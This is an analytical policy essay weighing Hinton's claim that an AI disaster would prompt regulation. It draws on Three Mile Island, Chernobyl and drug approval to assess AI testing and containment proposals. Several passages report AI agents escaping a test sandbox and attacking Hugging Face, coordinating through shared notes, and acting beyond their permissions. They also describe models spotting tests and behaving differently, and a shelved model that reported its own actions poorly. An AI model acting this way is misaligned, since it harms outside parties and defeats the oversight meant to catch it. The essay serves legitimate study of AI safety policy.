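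Hinton is an expert on neural networks, so he is worth listening to on how fast AI models will improve and whether they will do things nobody intended, which is the first step in his argument. His expertise gives him no special knowledge of how long engineers need to restart a grid or rebuild a bank's records, and a similar gap in knowledge led to his mistake about radiologists. Power engineers and payment specialists know those systems far better, but their confidence comes mostly from experience with human attackers, and they may underestimate how quickly AI agents are improving.

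## Whether a disaster would make governments act

Hinton said only that an AI "Chernobyl" "may be enough" to get people's attention and that it would make leaders other than Trump "sit up and take notice", as Landymore reported. He did not say that those leaders would pass laws or that the laws would work.

Hinton thinks a disaster might be enough to make governments act, but he did not say that one is necessary. That claim comes from reporters' summaries, such as TechRadar's line that it "may take a major catastrophe" before governments regulate AI. He has kept asking governments to act without one. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reported. In November he took his warnings to EU leaders in Dublin.

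Hinton makes an exception for Trump, whom he expects to ignore the disaster. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) describes an interview three weeks earlier in which Hinton criticised the president's understanding of AI. The exception matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so Trump has more direct power over them than any other leader. Other governments could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

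In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, describes an AI company's chief executive who thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was "the best we can hope for". The executive reasoned that only such a disaster would bring regulation, and that without regulation a much bigger one would end humanity. Company leaders who tried to slow down would "just get replaced". Russell also told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt politicians into acting.

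Governments have already regulated AI without waiting for a disaster. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and a California law requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents took effect in January 2026, months before the break-in at Hugging Face became known. The executive's view, which is second-hand, is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is also convenient for an executive, because it implies that companies can do little in the meantime. More plausibly, governments may need a disaster before they pass rules strict enough to stop a company from releasing a model.

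### How a disaster becomes law

Political scientists call a sudden disaster that pushes a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon, who made the term popular through his research on the US Congress, divided policymaking into three mostly separate "streams": problems that people worry about, proposals that experts and campaigners have already worked out, and politics, such as who is in power and what voters will accept. A new law becomes likely when all three come together. A disaster supplies the problem, but somebody must already have a proposal, and politicians must be willing to adopt it.

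Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He has since become more doubtful about how much people learn from such events. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he calls a work in progress, he writes that his earlier theory was too mechanical. He had assumed that a disaster clarifies the cause of a problem and so narrows the debate about what to do. He now thinks a disaster often widens the debate, because everyone with a favourite policy presents it as the remedy. A disaster can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it doesn't guarantee any change.

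Four things have to go right before a disaster leads to a useful law.

**People have to keep paying attention.** Birkland looks for a disaster's effects in the two years after it, but attention sometimes fades much sooner. So supporters of a new law hurry to pass it, while opponents try to delay it until the public starts thinking about the cost.

**For a disaster to make governments act, people have to agree on its cause.** After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes, so politicians could choose whichever explanation suited them.

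**Someone needs a proposal ready.** Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could move that fast because conservatives had wanted many of the law's provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year after them.

For a disaster to lead to a new policy, a government body must have the power to carry it out. Congress does not run American schools and cannot easily restrict violent entertainment, so after the school shootings it mainly approved harsher penalties and funding for school security.

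The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is an example of a disaster that led to a new law. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Lawmakers had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so they already had plenty of draft legislation. The cause was clear, and Birkland thinks that pictures of oil-covered animals in a supposedly untouched wilderness made the spill much more shocking than one in an industrial port would have been.

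A Chernobyl-scale AI incident would easily attract attention, since millions of people would be without power or money. Proposals for testing AI models already exist, and several countries have institutes that could do some of the work. Agreement on the cause is the condition least likely to be met. A grid that an AI agent has attacked looks like any other broken grid, and nothing visible connects the damage to AI in the way that oil-covered birds connect damage to an oil spill. An investigation as slow as the one into the Iberian blackout would take nearly half of Birkland's two years.

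### What followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The two accidents in Hinton's comparison led to very different responses. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The members included a state governor, a trade union leader, a nuclear engineer and a woman who lived near the plant. Over six months, they took more than 150 formal depositions and heard witnesses under oath.

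In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations, not equipment. Engineers had prepared for dramatic failures, such as a huge pipe breaking, and paid too little attention to combinations of small ones. In an earlier, similar incident at Davis-Besse, operators had wrongly turned off an emergency cooling system. An engineer at the reactor's supplier asked for clear new instructions, but the company issued none in the 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators made the same kind of mistake.

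The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended strict government standards, but it did not want simply to add more rules. It thought existing regulations were so complicated that people had begun to confuse obeying them with being safe. It also told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. The commission took no position on whether the country should keep building nuclear plants.

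Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. The commentator Devanney points out that no law created it. He argues that the companies set it up because American law makes them share the cost of a serious nuclear accident, so each one stands to lose money if another is careless. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

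Ten years after Three Mile Island, the government's nuclear regulator, the NRC, reported that it and the industry had made substantial changes, though some of the work was unfinished. The accident is evidence that a warning shot can be enough, since it killed nobody yet led to a serious investigation and a lasting system of inspections. But it sped up a political change that had already begun. Birkland notes that about five years before the accident, Congress had broken up the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and that support for the industry was already falling. The industry also argued that its backup systems had worked, which was easier to say because the accident had caused so little visible harm.

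AI companies have less reason than nuclear plant operators to inspect one another. They don't share the losses from one another's accidents, and a disaster caused by one company's model might even send customers to its competitors. The outside study of the Hugging Face intrusion, which three people did in six days, was also far smaller than the Kemeny Commission's investigation of Three Mile Island.

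Chernobyl led to international agreements within months. The Soviet government had waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and other countries learned of the accident after air monitors in Sweden detected radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Governments adopted a second convention, on emergency help, the same day as the first. It requires countries to list the experts and equipment they could send but lets each country decide whether to send them, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

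Neither treaty made reactors safer. Governments could agree on them quickly partly because warning neighbouring countries is a small burden. Agreement on safety took much longer, as the table shows.

| Response | Time after the accident | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny report | 7 months | Recommended changes to the US regulator and industry |
| INPO | Within 9 months | Began inspections of US plants by the industry itself |
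| Two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | Required warnings and arranged emergency help |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | 3 years | Extended reviews by fellow operators to other countries |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Set general safety duties, with countries reviewing one another's reports |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, did not take effect until 1996, and it has no penalties for countries that fall short. Engineers modified the other Chernobyl-type reactors without waiting for the convention, to correct the worst design faults. But the Chernobyl plant kept producing electricity until 2000.

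If governments responded to an AI disaster as they did to Chernobyl, they might agree within months to warn one another about dangerous incidents, but binding international rules on what companies may build could take a decade. That may be too late if superintelligence arrives soon, as Hinton expects.

### How Chernobyl slowed nuclear power

Chernobyl's largest effect may have been that countries built fewer reactors. In the 15 years before the accident, about 20 new reactors a year began operating worldwide. Five years after it, the average had fallen to four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

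*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year after the accident. Over 38 years, that adds up to 389 fewer operating reactors across the 34 countries, with nearly all of the shortfall in democracies.

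Countries that did not build reactors burned more coal, oil and gas. To estimate the harm, the researchers used satellite data to measure how much the air in nearby cities improved when a nuclear plant opened. They calculated that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution. They estimate that the plants that were not built would have saved about 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in the United Kingdom.

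They rightly warn readers not to take this total literally. The 816,000 years are per plant, but the 389 are reactors, and many plants have several. Their pollution data also begin in 2001, 15 years after the accident. They could not estimate how many lives having fewer reactors might have saved by preventing accidents.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. A reactor takes many years to plan and build, so some of the drop in new reactors around 1990 came from a lack of orders around 1980, before the accident. Scientific American attributes the slowdown to slower growth in electricity demand and high construction costs as well as fear. In 1974, American officials expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. In 2016, about 500 would have met average demand.

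The paper's evidence about lobbying is more useful for judging Hinton's argument. Makarin and colleagues studied US congressional votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and the companies' donations rose. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other newspapers.

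In the British Parliament, members sponsored by miners' unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power. They did not speak more about health in general, which suggests that they were not simply concerned about public safety. None of this proves that donations or union sponsorship changed anyone's mind, because donors also choose politicians who already agree with them. But it fits Birkland's account, in which groups use a disaster to promote what they already wanted.

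The slowdown may have made some nuclear power less safe. Democracies still needed electricity, so they kept old reactors running past their retirement dates instead of replacing them with newer designs. Makarin and colleagues found that older reactors have more accidents. A blanket ban on AI tools after a blackout could backfire in a similar way if it stopped power companies and banks from using AI to find flaws in old software while criminals kept using it to attack them.

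Some politicians now regret the retreat from nuclear power, which produced about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 and now produces about 15%. Fortune (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, calling Europe's decision to turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". She was speaking during an energy crisis caused by a war in the Middle East, when imported fuel looked especially risky.

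Chernobyl is therefore an awkward model for Hinton. It made people pay attention, but governments and voters in many countries responded by building less nuclear power, and were much slower to agree on how to make it safe. Someone who mainly wants AI to slow down might welcome a similar result, but Hinton also wants proper testing, which fear alone would not produce.

### How governments have reacted since July

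The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether governments need a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before they act. The American authorities' meeting with the heads of banks in April showed that officials had begun to worry about AI and cyberattacks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The companies and some American states were the first to react to the break-in. By late August, OpenAI had paused some of its work on new models and delayed the release of one called Astra. That week, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed evidence from OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident. Axios reported that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents. These investigations could uncover facts that OpenAI has not published. But attorneys general enforce existing law, so an investigation does not by itself create new rules for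 AI.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, and one is still a discussion draft. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, when its unfinished bills will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

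President Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner (October 2026). In early November he told reporters he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

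Hinton was therefore too dismissive if he meant that nothing could get Trump's attention, but he may still be right that attention alone won't get Trump to regulate. The cause of the change in tone is also unclear. Between July and November, several AI company leaders called for a slowdown, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly of human extinction, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had used government websites in unexpected ways.

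China's government has also become more openly worried. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control. The warning fits the summer's events, although Chinese officials had already been working on AI rules for years.

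These reactions count against the claim that only a catastrophe can make governments act. A break-in that most people never noticed was followed by investigations, bills, a task force and warnings from the American and Chinese governments. But the reactions also give Hinton some support, because none has yet produced a binding national rule that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

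It is too early to treat the lack of such a rule as a failure. OpenAI announced its involvement in the break-in on 21 July, so by early December governments had had about four and a half months to respond. At the same point after Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission had not yet reported. If there is still no such rule by the summer of 2028, two years after the break-in, it will be much more reasonable to conclude that the break-in was not enough to make governments act.

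In Kingdon's terms, AI already has a recognised problem and several proposals, but the United States lacks the political agreement to adopt one. A national blackout might change that by making it risky for politicians to oppose regulation. It could also leave them just as divided, with each side more certain that it had been right.

### What could go wrong after a disaster

Several organisations would have reasons to dispute the cause. Criminals might, for example, use a freely downloadable AI model to break into a power company through a software flaw it had failed to fix, cutting off electricity to a whole region. The AI developer could blame the criminals and the power company's poor security. The power company could blame the developer for releasing the model. The power company's software supplier could say that a fix had been available for weeks. All three would be partly right, and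 a government that did not want to regulate AI could choose the explanation that required only better security at power companies.

If an attacker was responsible, countries might also blame one another. Chernobyl was an accident, which made cooperation possible even during the Cold War. A blackout caused by a rogue AI agent might have a similar effect, since every country could imagine it happening at home. But AI is more likely to cause a Chernobyl-scale incident through an attack directed by people. If Americans believed that Chinese or Russian hackers had caused a long blackout, they would probably demand retaliation and stronger defences. They might also want to build more powerful AI faster to stay ahead of the enemy, which is the opposite of what Hinton wants.

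Governments could also use the emergency to take powers that have little to do with preventing another disaster. The Patriot Act made it easier to prosecute crimes related to terrorism, but the September 2001 hijackers succeeded partly because they could carry weapons onto planes and get through unlocked cockpit doors. Congress addressed those weaknesses in other legislation. After an AI disaster, a government might demand access to everyone's conversations with chatbots, or ban downloadable models without checking whether the attackers had used one. Such measures would be easiest to pass in the first weeks, before investigators knew what had happened.

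Campaigners can reduce these dangers by preparing good proposals in advance, since politicians in a hurry tend to use what is available. Governments can also decide beforehand who will investigate a serious AI incident and give the investigators the power to demand records from the companies involved. Carter took only two weeks to appoint the Kemeny Commission after the Three Mile Island accident, but evidence from an AI incident may be easier to lose than evidence from a damaged reactor. A company can delete an agent's records in seconds, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model may not have kept any.

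## What testing AI models like medicines would involve

Politicians who want a proposal ready before a disaster could start with Hinton's, which would require AI companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, four weeks before The Guardian published its interview, he said that a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, before it can sell a new drug, and that this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Hinton thought AI should face at least the same requirement, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

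Hinton had made a vaguer proposal in June 2024, that governments should force AI companies to run safety experiments, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024). The comparison with medicines came up at a closed briefing for US senators that he attended shortly before the podcast, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He left slightly more optimistic about politicians, but said the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

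Amprazis's *Ο νονός της AI Geoffrey Hinton λέει πως η ανθρωπότητα ίσως ήταν* (2026) reports that Hinton repeated the proposal in The Guardian. KamuSosyal's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanından yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports that he asked again for urgent independent safety checks in Dublin. These accounts do not specify which models would need approval, what the tests would measure or how much risk would be acceptable. Drug regulators have spent decades working out their answers to such questions.

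### How a medicine gets approved

In the United States, a new drug normally goes through these steps:

1. **Laboratory work.** Scientists test the drug on cells and animals to look for poisonous effects and choose a safe starting dose.
2. **Permission to test it on people.** The company sends its results and its plan for the trial to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop it. An independent ethics committee must also agree.
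3. **Phase 1.** Between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find out what dose is safe.
4. **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first good evidence of whether it works.
5. **Phase 3.** Usually 300 to 3,000 patients take part. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that they can tell which effects come from the drug.
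6. **The decision.** FDA scientists review the evidence and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use.
7. **Watch after sale.** Doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can demand new warnings or further studies, or take the drug off the market.

The FDA's rough figures imply that only about six in every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 trials get through phase 3.

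The main principle is that the maker must show the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans, but a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, the law changed in 1962 to require the FDA's explicit approval. A regulator short of staff or time therefore delays a drug, whereas before 1962 it might have let a dangerous one through.

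### What corresponds in AI

| Step for a medicine | Closest equivalent for an AI model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Tests in a sandbox | A failed sandbox can expose outsiders to harm |
| Permission for human trials | No general equivalent | Companies decide for themselves when to run a risky test |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Access for a few chosen testers | No standard number of testers or length of test |
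| Phase 3 | Release to a limited group of customers | No comparison group or agreed measure of harm |
| Regulator's decision | The developer's own decision in most countries | Nobody outside the company has to agree |
| Watch after sale | Monitoring and incident reports | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, which would be difficult to copy for AI models. It may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. But the same AI model can translate a letter, advise a patient and search a power company's software for flaws, and a regulator can't use the benefits of the first two to decide how much risk to accept from the third. A regulator could approve uses separately, for example by allowing a model to do general office work but letting only verified security staff use its hacking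 abilities. It would then have to test whether ordinary users could get around the limit.

Weighing benefits against harm also requires an estimate of the harm. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk from AI was at a New York City Council hearing. A drug company that gave the FDA that answer would not get its drug approved. Under Hinton's principle, an AI company's uncertainty would also be a reason to refuse approval.

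The people at risk during a medical trial are mostly volunteers, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In this respect, AI testing is more like research on dangerous viruses, where an accident can harm people with no connection to the laboratory.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous failure in each run is p, the chance of getting n clean runs is

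(1 − p)^n

The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

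AI companies can run far more tests than that, but people also use their models far more often. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with a test that finds no failures, and how many failures a day that rate would cause at a million runs a day.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be | Failures a day could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
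| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, so a model that passes 10,000 runs may never fail. But a regulator would need about 1.1 billion test runs without a failure to rule out more than one failure a year in a model used a million times a day. At $10 a run, the test would cost $11 billion, about 11 times what Hinton said it takes to satisfy the FDA. Ruling out more than one failure a day would cost $30 million.

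The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Running the same ten tasks 1,000 times each provides much evidence about those tasks but little about any others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Failures of this kind come in clusters, and a very large cluster may follow a long clean record.

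Attackers also deliberately look for ways to make a model's safeguards fail. If a safeguard fails once in 3,300 attempts, a criminal who tries 10,000 times has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. He can then reuse or sell whatever worked.

Tests are therefore much better at finding dangerous behaviour than at proving its absence. When the behaviour is common, they can find it quickly. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, so a regulator would not have needed millions of runs to find the problem. IT之家 reported that OpenAI shelved its newest model in the autumn after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and respect limits on its actions. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at long, difficult tasks but still had weaknesses in handling permissions and reporting its own actions.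 A test can thus stop a release even without legal force, if the company is willing to act on the result.

### Why a model may behave differently after the test

A pill has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an AI model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, tools and safeguards around it, which change after release. In the CritBench tests, better tools alone made a downloadable model far more capable, so a regulator who had tested it with ordinary tools would have badly underestimated what it could do.

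Developers also update their models, and users find ways around safeguards. One former insider told the New York hearing that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later", as Gioino reported. Drug companies need approval for important changes to how they make a medicine. AI companies might need a similar rule, but repeating every test after each update would be slow, and testing only the big updates would require criteria for which ones count as big.

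Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked several leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A drug cannot act differently because researchers are watching, though patients in a trial may. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test, however, could pass and then cause harm in real use.

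In Anthropic's cases, Claude made the opposite mistake and attacked real companies partly because it treated them as part of a simulation. Making a test look real isn't enough on its own, and neither is telling the model that the test isn't real. Testers need to try both and compare the results with what the model does in ordinary use. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that doubts about the science of testing remain even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

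### Why a check before release would come too late

The most serious weakness in Hinton's proposal is that the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test of the kind he wants to require. Nearly all the attacking agents ran on a model that was not yet on sale, so a law against releasing unsafe models would not have stopped the attack. Such a law might also have led companies to run more hacking tests with the safeguards switched off.

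Companies also use unreleased models for their own research and programming. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sam Manning and Alan Chan, the lead author on a recent paper with Hinton and others, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A model could do a great deal of damage before it is released to customers.

Drug regulation covers trials as well as sales. The FDA can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes a pill, and large trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. If OpenAI had needed outside permission to run ExploitGym, an inspector could have checked the sandbox first. An independent safety officer with the power to stop the test might have done so on 27 June, when staff advised that it could continue. But the inspector or the officer might have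 made the same mistake as OpenAI's own staff, who had believed that the sandbox was good enough.

Governments could step in even earlier by requiring a licence to train the most capable models. A group of Chinese and Western scientists came close to this when they recommended compulsory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of ability, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Their proposal covered copies of models that anyone can download. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so a licensing body would have to estimate this from computing power and earlier models, or test the model at several points during training. Fortune (2024) described a later call by scientists for "tripwires", warning levels agreed in advance that trigger stricter precautions.

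Monitoring after release would catch some of what the earlier tests missed. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a new trial showed that long-term use increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. Unlike a drugmaker, an AI company can cut off every customer at once by switching off a model on its own servers. It cannot do this with a model that people have downloaded, so the decision to release matters much more for those models.

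Against the kind of incident Hinton forecasts, a release check would help most with people who use a company's model to attack a power grid or a payment system. Testers could find out how much the model helps them and whether its safeguards hold. The check would help least with rogue agents inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began. Attackers could also turn to downloadable models from countries that did not take part. Those models are only months behind the frontier at hacking.

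### The laws and institutes that already exist

Several governments test AI models, but few can stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies for early access to models. The Trump administration blocked American companies from providing that access until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). AI agents also took unauthorised actions in the institute's own tests, so moving tests from companies to the government does not make the tests safe.

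The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. That is hard to accept for an unreleased model, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. An accompanying code of practice asks developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, but signing it is voluntary.

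American states rely mainly on disclosure. California makes large developers publish a safety plan, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also assess the danger from models they use internally and send summaries to the state, which at least covers the period before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An annual audit is more like a financial audit than the approval of a drug, because a company could release several models between audits.

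China already has something closer to approval before release. Companies must pass a security assessment and register many chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public. This system shows that a large country can make AI companies wait for permission. But the assessment mostly covers a model's output, including political content that the government forbids, and a model that gives only acceptable answers could still be dangerous as an agent.

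### What Congress and Amodei propose

The three main proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's comparison of the bills (December 2026). They differ in how the government's power to block a model would work.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Government's power over release | Other main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
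| EU AI Act | In force | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Developers test models and report incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | No approval required | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Could block | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Could block | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm |
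| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Would have to approve | Evaluations |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed | Outside testing required | Power to block risky training, evaluators inside companies |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a company could not sell an advanced model until the government agreed, even if officials were slow or undecided. The other two bills would give the government a power to block models, more like the FDA's before 1962. That power works if officials notice the danger in time and are willing to confront a large company.

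The SAFE AI Act would restrict the release of models less but oversee more of what happens inside the companies. Government evaluators at OpenAI might have seen the warning signs in May and June. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions, which would give them a financial reason to prevent accidents. The draft lets the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would start after 2027, too late to prevent the disaster Hinton predicts.

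Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed rules that also begin before release. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September he called for companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do so. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training.

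His outline also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Drug approval has no equivalent, because a new medicine does not help chemists invent its successor. The wait would give evaluators time to study a model before it could influence later ones, and it addresses Hinton's worry about recursive self-improvement more directly than a check before sale. But 60 days may be too short. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first note an agent left for others and the first commands on a Hugging Face server, and managers still did not understand what was happening.

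### The letter on containment

Hinton has also supported rules that would apply before AI models are released. On 13 October he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks. EFE's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 420. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want governments to make public eventually.

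Reuters reported that the signatories want advanced models to start out isolated from outside networks and under independent supervision. Вильтовский writes in *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»* that autonomous models would stay off the internet until someone had shown they were safe. This applies the main principle of drug approval earlier, when it is more useful. It also fits the July intrusion much better than a check before sale.

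The scientists argue in their letter that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. The scientists asked companies to adopt strict containment immediately while governments worked out binding rules. If governments negotiate as slowly as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, companies' own precautions will be the only ones in place during the period Hinton is worried about.

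Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to human existence. He may be right, but that is hardly an argument against containment standards. Engineers write standards for bridges and boilers because such failures can kill people.

A better objection is that OpenAI already meant to isolate its agents. They escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, so a rule that only required isolation would not have stopped them. The standards would have to include repeated attempts to break the sandbox, monitoring by people who can stop the test, and some way to check that companies comply. Isolation also limits what testers can learn. A model that has never had internet access may behave differently once it does, so someone eventually has to test it with access.

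### Cost, delay and capture

Hinton's figure of a billion dollars makes his proposal sound more expensive than it needs to be. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that developing a new drug typically cost about that much, but their figure covers research and failed drugs as well as the trials the FDA requires. The largest AI companies could afford extensive tests. A university or small company releasing a model for free probably could not, which is a good reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models. The danger of this limit is that a smaller model with the right tools may be more capable than its size suggests.

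Delay is a harder problem. Drug trials often take six years or more, while AI companies may replace a model within months. A test as long as phase 3 would often end after the developer had moved on to a newer model. Supporters of a slowdown may welcome the delay, but defenders would also have to wait for new models. In August, signatories of a letter on cyber defence urged leading AI companies to give people who protect critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If a new model can find flaws in a grid's software, the grid's engineers need it before criminals get something similar.

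The FDA also partly addresses this problem by letting some seriously ill patients take a drug before it is approved if they have no good alternative. An AI regulator could similarly let power companies and banks use a model under supervision while tests continued. That would reduce the harm from delay, but each early user would give attackers another place to try to steal access.

Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to protect itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in December. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that leading Western developers supported outside rules while supporters of downloadable models were much less keen. The division matches their commercial interests. Anthropic or OpenAI could afford expensive tests more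 easily than a small competitor could, and a rule requiring developers to control a model after release could prevent them from offering it for download.

Large companies may support a rule for selfish reasons even when it makes the public safer, so their support is a reason to examine the rule's details but does not settle whether the rule is good. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small companies but would miss a small one that built a dangerous model.

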